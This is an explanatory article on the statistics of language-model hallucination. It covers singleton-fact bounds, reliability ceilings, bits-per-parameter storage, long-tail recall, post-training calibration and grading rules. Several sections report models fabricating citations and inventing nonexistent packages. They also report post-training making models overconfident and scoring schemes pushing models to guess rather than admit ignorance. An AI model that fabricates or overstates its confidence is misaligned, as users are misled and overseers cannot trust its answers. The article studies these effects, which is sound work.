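Suppose that every statement in the data is true. An exact model would then never produce a false statement in a context that occurs in the data, because it would give zero probability to anything its source couldn't write. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, but add that such a model would need a prohibitively large amount of training data. Their theorem and an earlier one by two of them are about models that learn from a finite sample.

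The earlier theorem, from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) by Kalai and Vempala, concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. Suppose the training data contain a million documents that each state one such fact, and 200,000 of those facts appear in only one document. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 20% of new documents will state a fact that the training data lack.

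A calibrated model has to leave roughly 20% of its probability for statements it has never seen. It can't tell which of these are true, and there are far more false ones, because a person can have only one of many possible lunches. If false statements outnumber true ones a thousand to one, nearly all of the 20% goes to falsehoods. In outline, Kalai and Vempala prove that

$$\text{hallucination rate}\;\ge\;\text{share of singletons}-\text{miscalibration}-\text{small terms}.$$

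The small terms shrink as the data grow and as false statements outnumber true ones by a wider margin. A model that only repeated its training text would state no falsehoods, but it would assign zero probability to a fifth of new documents, so its loss would be infinite.

*Innovation* (2026) explains that a fact in Kalai and Vempala's framework is anything the source of the documents can produce. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a correct one. Their theorem is therefore about failures to match the data. Such a failure is also a failure to tell the truth only if the data contain all the relevant truths and nothing false.

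### Why generating valid text is hard

Kalai and colleagues extend the result to other kinds of error and to models that answer prompts. They show that a model that rarely produces errors could also be used to recognise them, so models must make errors wherever valid statements are hard to distinguish from invalid ones.

Let $V$ be the set of valid texts and $E$ the set of plausible errors. Suppose we label a text valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$ and invalid otherwise, then test these labels on a mixture of half real texts and half randomly chosen errors. Let $a$ be the fraction of the errors that are mislabeled and $b$ the fraction of the real texts that are mislabeled.

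Each mislabelled error has a probability above $1/|E|$, so the model produces one of them with a probability of at least $a$. If the model is calibrated at this threshold, it also gives about a fraction $b$ of its own probability to texts labelled invalid. Valid texts can account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of that, because each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, and the rest must belong to errors. The model's error rate is therefore at least about $a+b$, which is twice the rate at which the labels are wrong:

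$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\;2\times\text{labelling error}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta.$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference between the share of real texts above the threshold and the share of the model's own texts above it. Training tends to keep this calibration error small. For an exact model, $a$ is zero and $b$ is at most $|V|/|E|$, so the bound is zero or negative and does not rule out a model that makes no errors.

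Birthdays are a useful example of the bound because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. Suppose a billion training examples state birthdays, and 20% of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. If $\delta$ is zero, the version of the theorem for arbitrary facts gives an error rate of at least 18.9%, with 99% confidence. Kalai and colleagues also describe an efficient method whose error rate is at most about 20%, so the bound is nearly tight. The number of people mentioned once matters because it indicates how many questions will be about people the training data never mention, so the errors don't have to be about the people mentioned once.

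The general bound also covers questions that can be answered by a rule the model fails to apply. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 chatbot, how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3". The same company's R1 model, which writes out its reasoning first, counts letters reliably, so a better model fixed an error that more examples of birthdays would not have fixed.

Neither theorem makes hallucination inevitable. A program that looks up a fixed list of answers and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no errors, though it is a poor model of text. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for errors about facts that appear several times or follow a rule, as in arithmetic. Whether chatbots learn to admit ignorance depends on post-training, and Kalai and colleagues argue that tests discourage this by rewarding guesses.

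A fully converged model would not produce these hallucinations. But the share of facts that appear only once in the data can fall so slowly as the data grow that there may never be enough text to reach convergence.

### Is there a ceiling on reliability?

Majumdar claims that some unreliability would remain even with unlimited data, because a prompt often leaves the answer open. Write $X$ for the prompt and $Y$ for the target answer. The proposed ceiling is

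$$R^*=\frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)}=1-\frac{H(Y\mid X)}{H(Y)},$$

the share of the uncertainty about the answer that the prompt removes. A model that sees only the prompt can't produce an output that contains more information about the answer than the prompt does. This is called the data processing inequality, and Majumdar concludes that no model can be more reliable than $R^*$.

The inequality is sound, but a model's share of correct answers can exceed $R^*$. Suppose two questions are equally common and the only answers are A and B. In the data, A follows the first question 90% of the time, and B follows the second 90% of the time. The entropy of the answer is 0.693 nats before we see the question and 0.325 nats afterwards, so $R^*$ is 53%. But a model that always gives the more common answer agrees with the data 90% of the time, and it is right every time if the more common answers are also the true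 ones.

The ceiling is also hard to apply to factual questions. Majumdar includes missing world knowledge in what the prompt doesn't specify. But if every text names the same capital of Canada, the question alone determines the answer, and $R^*$ for that question leaves no gap. If we instead treat the capital as unknown, the model's parameters contain information about it that the prompt doesn't, because the model was trained on text about Canada. The theorem assumes that no such information reaches the output. Its limit applies to things that can't be learned from the prompt or the training data, such as which way a coin has just landed.

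In open-ended tasks, entropy can remain even when every answer is good. If a prompt asks for a poem and a thousand good poems are equally likely, the remaining entropy is 6.9 nats, but a model could still write a good poem every time. Majumdar allows for this with computer code, where different programs count as the same answer if they pass the same tests. For creative writing, however, he argues that a permanent gap remains because quality depends on taste. That may be true, but this claim about readers doesn't follow from the entropy.

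Two other parts of the argument do follow from entropy alone. The expected loss can't be lower than $H(Y\mid X)$, because it equals that entropy plus a KL divergence, which is never negative. And extra context, such as a retrieved document, can raise the ceiling but never lower it, if the entropy of the answers stays the same. For example, "When does the meeting start?" has many possible answers until the context includes the calendar.

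Majumdar also states that the loss approaches this floor as parameters and data grow. The argument for this requires much more than entropy. It assumes that the structure of the training tasks follows power laws, that the model learns this structure at the same rate as a simpler statistical method would, and that larger models can represent more and more of it. Like other theories of scaling laws, it assumes that the model can converge and then derives how fast.

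### Facts that change

Kalai and Vempala's proof assumes a world that doesn't change. In the real world, even a model that matched error-free text exactly would start to go out of date once its developers stopped collecting data, and more text from the same period wouldn't help. Suppose 20% of companies change their chief executive each year. A model that had learned every name correctly would be wrong about 20% of them after one year and, if none of the old executives returned, 36% after two.

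Adding new text helps only gradually if the old text stays in the corpus, because an exact model splits its probability between the old and new names unless the context shows the date. Putting a date in the prompt doesn't help if the data end before that date. Texts mention future years mainly in forecasts and fiction, so an exact model would continue the prompt as a forecast or as fiction.

*Truth Knows No Language* (2025), which tested truthfulness in several languages, found that models did better on questions about universal knowledge than on those whose answers depend on time or context. The usual remedy is to put the current fact in the prompt, for instance from a web search. McKenzie and colleagues worried that larger models might ignore such facts. One of their tasks redefined π as 462 and then asked for its first digit, and in every series of models they tested, the largest did worse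 than the smallest.

An exact model should do better at this. When writers announce a new definition or a new chief executive, what they write next usually reflects the change, so the true conditional distribution favours the updated answer.

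## How does factual recall change with model size?

A model that matched its data exactly would reproduce every fact its data establish, but a real model has to store those facts in a limited number of parameters. Grammar takes up relatively few of them, because a model that has learned that English adjectives usually come before nouns can apply the rule to millions of sentences it has never seen. But it has to store each person's birthday separately, because one person's birthday doesn't help predict anyone else's.

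Specifying one of 365 equally likely dates takes $\log_2 365$, or about 8.5 bits, so a billion unrelated birthdays take about 8.5 billion bits. Better training can bring a model closer to this limit, but nothing can store the birthdays in fewer bits. The number of arbitrary facts a model can recall therefore depends on how many bits its parameters can hold.

### About two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured models' capacity to store facts using invented people. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and pronoun, which together contain 47.6 bits of information per person. They trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of 10,000 to 10 million such people.

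The average loss would have been a poor measure of what the models knew, because most words in a biography, such as "received mentorship and guidance from faculty members", carry no facts. Allen-Zhu and Li instead added up the loss on only the tokens that state a name or a detail. A model that knows nothing about a person has a loss of 47.6 bits on the details, and a model that knows them all has a loss of zero, so the difference shows how much it has stored. With $n$ people and all losses in bits,

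$$\text{stored bits}\approx n\,(47.6-\text{loss on details})+n\,(\log_2 N_0-\text{loss on names}),$$

where $N_0$ is the 160 million possible names. Even a perfect model has a loss of $\log_2 n$ on names, because any of the $n$ people could come next. For a million people, knowing who exists therefore adds about 7.3 bits per person. The whole collection contains about 55 million bits, which would fill 27 million parameters at 2 bits each.

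When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. If the data contained less than 1.8 bits per parameter, the models learned nearly all of it. The network's depth, width and design made little difference.

For facts that appeared only 100 times, capacity was lower, at about 1 bit per parameter. When seven eighths of the training tokens were irrelevant text, the capacity for these facts fell by a factor of 20, while the capacity for facts that appeared 1,000 times fell by a factor of only 1.3. Putting a marker before the useful text, much like a web address at the top of a Wikipedia page, limited the drop for facts that appeared 100 times to a factor of two.

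At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain combined. A real model of that size probably can't use all its capacity for facts, because it learns from messy text and also needs other skills. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that structured knowledge takes up space that arbitrary facts could otherwise use, leaving them an amount of memory orders of magnitude smaller than the raw parameter count.

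Most experiments find that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) found this for models with one layer and with twelve. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) dispute it in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, arguing that earlier studies underestimated capacity because they trained their models too little. They searched hard for good training settings, showed models each fact up to 40,000 times, and looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could learn a set of random facts perfectly. As the set grew from 45 facts to 49,920, the width needed grew only as the logarithm of the number of facts.

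The reported parameter count leaves out the table with one vector for each entity and relation, which grew with the number of facts. Random facts can't take up less space than the information they contain, so at a fixed numerical precision the total number of parameters must still grow at least in proportion to the number of facts. The result does suggest that 2 bits per parameter is too low an estimate for small, very thoroughly trained models.

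### Learning facts takes repetition as well as space

Hron, Culp and colleagues studied how large a model has to be before it rarely gets its own training facts wrong in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (2024). They trained models with 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters on statements from Google's knowledge graph, a database that links subjects to objects, such as albums to their track names. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it matched no object the training data gave for that subject and relation. Missing or false data therefore couldn't explain a wrong answer to a question from the training set.

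On the smallest dataset, of about 6.5 million facts, the largest and longest-trained model still hallucinated on about 5% of the facts it had seen. Reaching that rate required a model about ten times the size given by Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for that amount of data. Getting close to the lowest rate possible at a given size also required at least 20 passes over the data. Always choosing the most likely token cut the 5% rate to about 1.5%, but the model then left out more of the valid answers when a question had several. No model hallucinated on less than 50% of the facts outside the training data, which suggests that most of these facts can't be worked out from the facts in the training data.

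Limited capacity probably wasn't the main obstacle. Even at 1 bit per parameter, the largest model could hold about 250 bits for each of the 6.5 million facts, and each fact was only about 13 tokens long. Each fact appeared in training at most 200 times, always in the same wording.

For models of a given size, training on ten times as many facts raised both the hallucination rate and the training loss. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, more data always lowers the loss. But new web text largely repeats familiar patterns and facts in different words, whereas each new statement in the knowledge graph is another fact to memorise.

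### Common facts come first

Some facts appear on the web far more often than others. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents that mention both a question's subject and its answer (*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, 2022). Models answered more accurately when there were more of these documents. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the researchers estimated that models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the data. Giving models documents to consult made their accuracy depend less on how many training documents contained the fact.

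In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) combined model size and rarity in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million works in the OpenAlex database, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32.

The models produced 8,913 references. An automated service called SourceVerify looked for each one and compared its title, authors, year, venue and identifier with the records it found. Another AI model judged whether each reference was relevant. The quality score multiplies the two results and runs from 0 to 1. Human reviewers agreed with SourceVerify in 94% of 301 ratings, and in every disagreement the service had failed to confirm a real paper. One of the researchers co-founded SourceVerify, but these checks suggest the service didn't inflate the scores.

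The main analysis covers 16 dense models, meaning models that use all their parameters for every token. They have 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and come from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The fitted formula is

$$\text{quality}=\sigma\big(1.48\log_{10}P+0.46\log_{10}S-5.19\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters in billions and $S$ is the number of published works on the topic. The function $\sigma$ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off near 0 and 1. The formula gives these scores:

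| Parameters | Topic with 1 million works | Topic with 1,000 works | Topic with 30 works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

Size and topic together explain 60% of the variation in quality ($R^2=0.60$). Within single model families, they explain 74% to 94%, although two of the families had only three models each. Much of the remaining variation comes from differences in training, since models with the same number of parameters could differ in quality by as much as 0.23.

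In a straight-line fit to the Llama models, the score rises by 0.22 for every tenfold increase in parameters. Across the families, a tenfold larger literature adds about 0.08. The sigmoid gives larger gains at its midpoint, 0.37 and 0.12 respectively, and smaller gains towards its ends. Under the sigmoid, a topic with a tenth of the literature needs about twice as many parameters for the same score.

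The references also fit the idea that models learn common facts first. The real papers that Llama 3.1 recalled had a median of 2,419 citations for the version with 8 billion parameters and 806 for the version with 405 billion, so the larger model recalled less famous papers. The smallest models mostly filled in a template. One with a billion parameters gave nine political science references, and eight of them were the same 1971 book listed under different years.

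The largest model of known size, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters. It scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural school dropout, though the constants printed in the paper give about 33 trillion. Both figures are far beyond the sizes of the models used for the fit. The school topic is also hard because the database has only 32 works on it, so a model has to name almost a third of them to give ten good references. On climate change, it can choose the ten it knows best. The number of works therefore reflects both how often a topic appears in training text and how many works a model can choose from, and Smith and colleagues couldn't separate the two.

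They explain the sigmoid by assuming that a model stores facts in overlapping patterns. Repetition strengthens a fact's pattern, and more parameters reduce interference from other facts. The model recalls the fact once its pattern is stronger than the interference. The data fit this explanation, but other mechanisms could produce the same curve.

An audit of commercial chatbots supports the effect of size, but newer models did not always do better. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) checked references from ten models and found that 11% to 57% were fabricated, depending on the model. GPT-5-nano fabricated 23% and the larger GPT-5-mini 11%. But Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 fabricated 57%, compared with 49% for the older Haiku 3.5.

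Size may also improve a model's general knowledge of a subject more than its knowledge of the details. *KGHaluBench* (2026) compared models of 8 to 32 billion parameters with larger commercial ones. The rate of hallucinations in which a model failed to identify the person or thing a question was about fell from 55% to 12%, while errors about particular facts fell by only about 25%.

### Do newer models store facts more efficiently?

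Smith and colleagues compared models of different sizes. Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, also examined whether newer models of the same size know more. Li's test has 1,400 questions, grouped into seven levels of obscurity, about facts such as when a particular museum opened or what a little-known computer scientist works on. Good reasoning doesn't help much with such questions, because even if a model can tell that a founding year falls within a certain 500-year period, it needs another 9 bits of information to pick the right year.

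In the first version of the paper, from April 2026, Li fitted a straight line to the scores of 89 open models against the logarithm of their size, with an $R^2$ of 0.917. Li used the line to estimate model sizes that developers keep secret, including 9.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

That version subtracted points for wrong answers. According to the paper, a model's score on a level could go below zero, but the code raised every negative score to zero. This mostly helped small models, which guess wrongly more often. Two outside researchers reran the code without this step, and $R^2$ fell to 0.815. They also flagged 131 of the questions (9.4%) as ambiguous or wrong, many because several people or places share a name. With both corrections, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion.

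Li has since revised the paper, dropping the penalty and 89 of the questions. Among 93 open models of known size, each tenfold increase in parameters now adds about 16 percentage points, with an $R^2$ of 0.91. The new estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15 trillion. Because the estimate changes this much with the scoring method, it is weak evidence of the model's undisclosed size.

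The choice of questions also partly explains the close fit. Li sorted the questions by which of six increasingly large models could answer them, and discarded those that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. Such questions are often ambiguous, but discarding them also removes evidence that recall can get worse with size.

The gain from size depends on how hard the questions are. A model with ten times as many parameters scores about 7 points higher on the easiest questions, 30 points higher on the fourth difficulty level and 2 points higher on the hardest. Because the levels improve at different model sizes, their average follows an almost straight line, just as staggered improvements on single tokens produce a smooth loss curve.

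Li's finding about time held in the reanalysis. At a fixed model size, accuracy changed by −0.1 percentage points a month in the first version and +0.13 in the revised one, and neither figure is clearly different from zero. The outside researchers repeated the comparison within vendors and model families, without the models that reason before answering, and with and without the raised scores. The trend was within 0.4 points a month of zero in every comparison.

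Other research reports that the number of parameters needed for a given level of general ability halves about every 3.5 months. Li calculates that accuracy would have risen by about 1.3 points a month if recall had improved at that rate. We would expect this difference if models can learn to store skills more compactly but can't do the same with arbitrary facts. Developers may also have shifted training towards code and reasoning and away from obscure facts, which could hide an improvement in storage. Because a refusal scores the same as a wrong answer, more cautious models can also score lower even if they store just as many facts.

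### Recognising what doesn't exist

The tests so far cover facts that exist, but a model may also need to recognise that something doesn't exist. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open models 270 programming requests that no one could fulfil. Some were for impossible tasks, such as counting exactly the different items in an endless stream with a fixed amount of memory. Others named a plausible software package or feature that nobody had published, such as "express-fastrouter". An AI judge, which agreed with human labels 94% of the time, decided whether each model had invented an answer.

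| Model size | Impossible tasks | Plausible but nonexistent items | Nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

The groups differ in age and training as well as size, so a comparison within one family is more informative. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, both invented answers to 46% of the requests. The larger model invented answers for 26% of the impossible tasks, compared with 30% for the smaller one, and for 80% of the nonexistent items, compared with 79%. The largest model in the study, DeepSeek-V3.2, accepted every nonexistent JavaScript and Rust package. But MiniMax-M3, with 428 billion parameters, invented answers for only 31% of the nonexistent items, so large models can do much better than most of this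 group did.

A model can learn a theorem once and apply it to many requests, but to detect that no published package has a particular ordinary-looking name, it needs a nearly complete list of packages, or at least a reliable way to tell that the name is unfamiliar. The models caught 86% of misspelled package names, where resemblance to a real name could serve as a clue, but accepted 94% of the invented JavaScript packages.

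A lower loss does little to stop a model from giving instructions for an invented package, because the training text never mentions the package's name. Instructions in real text are usually for packages that exist, so continuing with instructions is a reasonable prediction of the next text, even though it gives the user a bad answer.

*PhantomBench* (2026) found a similar problem with made-up concepts in general. Among the Qwen 3 models, larger versions mostly hallucinated less up to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion-parameter version did much worse. The same happened with the largest Llama 3 model, which has 70 billion parameters. These are chatbots, so differences in how readily they decline to answer may explain part of the reversal.

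### Accuracy that stalls while loss falls

*Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (Marín, 2025) reports that size hardly improves knowledge beyond 1 or 2 billion parameters. The study tested two older model families, OPT and Pythia, with up to 30 billion parameters. On 250 multiple-choice mathematics questions, accuracy stayed between 19% and 20% at every size, while the loss fell by 31%, from 3.1 to 2.1 nats. On arithmetic problems, however, accuracy rose from 2% to 31%.

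These results are weak evidence about factual recall because the questions come from abstract algebra and from college and high-school mathematics, which mostly require working something out. Guessing among four options would get 25% right, so the models probably either couldn't do the task at all or favoured certain letters. In another experiment in the same paper, two of the OPT models scored 44% and 50% on questions from the same benchmark, so the low scores may depend on which questions Marín used. Smith and colleagues asked for facts directly, as did Li, and both studies found steady gains far beyond 2 billion parameters.

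But the loss on a test can fall while accuracy stays flat. If Marín's loss is the one for the correct answer, as the paper's formula suggests, a drop from 3.1 to 2.1 nats means that the typical probability given to the correct answer rose from 4.5% to 12%. A model can make this improvement just by learning that the answer should be a letter from A to D, since giving each of the four letters 12% produces the lower loss without any knowledge of mathematics.

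Accuracy counts only whether the most likely answer is right. Suppose three models answer the same question:

| Model | Probability of the correct answer | Probability of the likeliest wrong answer | Loss (nats) | Marked as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 60% | 2.30 | Wrong |
| Medium | 30% | 40% | 1.20 | Wrong |
| Large | 36% | 34% | 1.02 | Right |

The first improvement lowers the loss by 1.1 nats but leaves accuracy unchanged. The second lowers it by only 0.18 nats but changes the answer from wrong to right. Accuracy also depends on the probability of the most likely wrong answer, which the loss on the correct answer doesn't include.

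Some wrong answers come from models that have partly stored the right one. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) added up the probabilities of different wordings of the correct answer at the moment a model committed to an answer. In 16% to 47% of hallucinations by instruction-tuned models, the correct answer already had substantial probability, and this share rose with model size. Tests that mark only the final answer can therefore underestimate how much a large model has stored.

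Across a whole benchmark, the jumps on single questions can still average out to a smooth curve. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted accuracy directly to training compute, without using the loss. With $Q$ for accuracy and $C$ for compute, their formula is

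$$-\ln Q=\frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}.$$

If accuracy starts at 50%, it rises to 71%, then 84%, then 92% as added compute repeatedly halves its negative logarithm. For multiple-choice tests, accuracy is first rescaled so that guessing counts as zero. Otherwise, a model that got 25% right by luck would appear to recall a quarter of the answers.

They fitted the formula to smaller training runs and used it to predict runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points across twelve benchmarks and 2.6 points on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. This is further evidence against an early ceiling on factual recall. Predicting the loss first and then converting it into accuracy worked less well, because the errors of the two steps add up.

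The formula assumes that accuracy reaches 100% with unlimited compute. Krajewski and colleagues chose this form because a perfect score is the highest possible, and they offer a version with a lower ceiling for benchmarks with mislabelled questions. Because the 100% limit is assumed, the formula's good short-range predictions don't show that a large enough model would know every answer, just as a fitted floor doesn't show that the loss would reach the entropy.

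How well loss predicts accuracy depends largely on whether the models were trained on the same text. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes research in which loss tracked ability closely across changes in size, design and even tokenizer, as long as the training data stayed the same. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites other work in which models with identical loss differed substantially on tasks. For example, a model trained on more encyclopedias and one trained on more code could have the same average loss but recall different facts.

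Models trained on the same data can store different amounts of factual knowledge. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, a network design used in the Llama models stored as much as GPT-2's when each fact appeared 1,000 times, but about 1.3 times less when each fact appeared only 100 times.

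## What does post-training do to the answer distribution?

Scaling laws describe base models, but most people use chatbots, which developers post-train for goals other than predicting text, such as pleasing users or solving problems. Even a base model that matched its data exactly would stop matching it after post-training.

Post-training often begins with more next-token prediction, this time on examples of good answers. The loss is the same as in pre-training, so the model moves towards the distribution of the examples. In reinforcement learning, the model instead generates its own answers. A program or another model gives each answer a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

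### The target of reinforcement learning

A model trained only for reward can drift a long way from ordinary text, so developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the old model. For one question, let $q_0(y)$ be the old probability of answer $y$, $q(y)$ the new one and $r(y)$ the reward. Training then tries to maximise

$$\sum_y q(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y q(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{q_0(y)}.$$

The second sum is the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one, and the positive number $\beta$ sets how much it counts. To find the best $q$, define

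$$q^*(y)=\frac{q_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Replacing $q_0$ in the objective with its expression in terms of $q^*$ gives

$$\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $q$, and the KL divergence is zero only when $q=q^*$. The best new probability is therefore proportional to the old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$.

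Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 40%, the correct answer earns a reward 1 higher than any other, and $\beta=0.5$. The odds of a correct answer start at 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. Multiplying them by $e^2$, or 7.39, raises them to 4.93, which is a probability of 83%. If the model matched its data before this training, it became more accurate by moving away from the data, and its gap from the data grew from zero to 0.47 nats.

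| $\beta$ | Probability of the correct answer | Gap from the data (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 40% | 0 |
| 2 | 52% | 0.03 |
| 1 | 64% | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 83% | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 99% | 2.09 |

The accuracy comes from the reward. If raters preferred a popular myth and gave it the extra point, the same formula would cut the probability of the correct answer from 40% to 8%.

Answers with equal rewards keep the same proportions relative to each other. If the 60% of wrong answers consisted of one error at 40% and another at 20%, the first would still be twice as likely after training, at 11% and 6%. An answer that started at one in a million would rise only to about seven in a million at $\beta=0.5$. With a penalty this strong, reinforcement learning mostly promotes answers the base model already gave some probability. The formula describes the optimum that training moves toward, and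 real training may stop short of it.

### Why confidence outruns accuracy

The 83% figure depends on the assumption that the model can predict which answer will earn the reward. It often can't do this on a new question, and in those cases the same training makes it overconfident.

A calibrated model might give its top answer a probability of 70% on each of a group of two-answer questions that look alike to it, and that answer is right on 70% of them. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.7 for the top answer and 0.3 for the alternative, a difference of 0.4. Post-training with $\beta=0.5$ then multiplies the odds of the top answer by $e^{0.4/0.5}=e^{0.8}$, which raises its probability to 84%, although it is still right on only 70% of the questions.

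The share of sampled answers that are correct rises from 58% to 64% because the model gives its most probable answer more often. But the model has learned no new facts, and its probabilities no longer match how often it is right.

In the best-known early case, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that the base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on a set of multiple-choice questions, and that post-training made the match worse. GPT-4 is now an old model, and multiple-choice questions are an easy case because the answer is a single letter.

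Nakkiran and colleagues tested models on free-text answers and found that the miscalibrated instruction-tuned models were usually overconfident. To see which kind of training was responsible, they compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers were fairly well calibrated. A third version, trained further on pairs of better and worse answers, was much worse calibrated.

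This fits their theory, which predicts calibration only for models trained with cross-entropy. Fine-tuning on examples keeps that loss, but preference training doesn't. However, the test covered only one family of models with 7 billion parameters, and under the theory a model trained for reward could still be calibrated.

When instruction-tuned models reasoned before answering, they were underconfident on grade-school mathematics and overconfident on harder problems. Underconfidence here means that a model's most common answer was nearly always right, even though many of its attempts reached a different answer.

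More capable models weren't clearly better calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues used accuracy as a stand-in for scale, since developers often keep training details secret. Among overconfident models, calibration error had little relation to accuracy, except that higher accuracy leaves less room for overconfidence. A model that is right 90% of the time can't overstate its accuracy by more than 10 percentage points.

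### Questions with no single right answer

Small differences in reward can also narrow a model's answers when many would be acceptable. Suppose a model is asked to name a city and gives each of ten cities a 10% probability. If raters slightly prefer a familiar city, so that its reward is half a point higher, that city's probability rises to 23% at $\beta=0.5$ and to 94% at $\beta=0.1$.

The variety of a model's answers doesn't consistently rise or fall with its size. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked three of Meta's Llama models how likely a traveller leaving Indianapolis would be to choose each of 300 American airports. Each model wrote out its probabilities 20 times. Across all its answers, the 8-billion-parameter model gave some probability to 100 different destinations, the 70-billion model to 32, and the 405-billion model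 to 54.

Across 20 traveller profiles, the largest model and the next largest agreed on the most likely destination only 30% of the time, so the largest was not simply refining the smaller model's choices. Repeated answers from the same model mostly agreed on the top five, so chance variation doesn't explain the difference. Preferences also changed with size in the study's other two families, Qwen and Mistral.

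The three Llama models disagree, so they can't all match one distribution. Differences in post-training may explain some of the disagreement, because the 70-billion model belongs to a newer release than Meta's only 405-billion model. The models also stated their probabilities in writing, which needn't match how often they would name each airport if asked for just one. Huang and colleagues had no record of what real travellers choose, so nobody can say whether 32, 54 or 100 destinations is closest to the truth.

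More training can widen a model's answers again. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 chat models, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, to draw random numbers from distributions named in the prompt. One of their two methods calculates the right probability for every next token. Suppose the prompt asks for a whole number from 1 to 12, all equally likely, and each digit is a token. The first token should be "1" a third of the time, because four of the twelve numbers begin with 1. After a "1", the tokens "0", "1" and "2" and the end of the answer should each have a probability of one quarter.

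The other method trains the model with the usual cross-entropy loss on numbers drawn from the distribution, and it worked about as well. Baldelli and colleagues tested the models on 12 types of distribution left out of training. The typical distance between a model's numbers and the requested distribution fell by a factor of two to four. The models also gave more varied answers when asked for things like a random city or animal, but some got worse at arithmetic.

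These results suggest that narrow answers come partly from how developers train a model, and that developers can change them without using a bigger model. But the distribution a user asks for can differ from the distribution of the data, as in the earlier example of people who write "heads" more often than the coin lands heads.

### Grading that rewards guesses

A chatbot can also say that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that chatbots do this too rarely because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model scored this way does better on average if it guesses when unsure, as a student would on an exam marked the same way.

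Imagine a model that faces 100 questions. It has a 96% chance of being right on 50 of them, a 50% chance on 30 and a 10% chance on the last 20. Here are its expected results under three rules for when to answer:

| When the model answers | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score with no penalty | Score minus one point per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 65 | 35 | 0 | 65 | 30 |
| With at least a 50% chance | 63 | 17 | 20 | 63 | 46 |
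| With a 96% chance | 48 | 2 | 50 | 48 | 46 |

The model has the same knowledge in every row. Under ordinary grading, the first row scores highest, although it contains 35 false statements. It scores lowest when each wrong answer loses a point. In general, if a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses $k$ points and declining to answer scores zero, a guess raises the expected score only when its chance of being right is above $k/(1+k)$. This threshold is 50% when $k$ is 1 and 80% when $k$ is 4.

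The formula for reinforcement learning shows how such grading can change how often a model attempts an answer. Suppose a model attempts 70% of a group of hard questions, declines the rest, and gets 20% of its attempts right. With $\beta=0.5$, one point for a right answer and no penalty for a wrong one, training raises the share it attempts to 78%. If each wrong answer loses a point, an attempt scores −0.6 on average, and the share falls to 41%.

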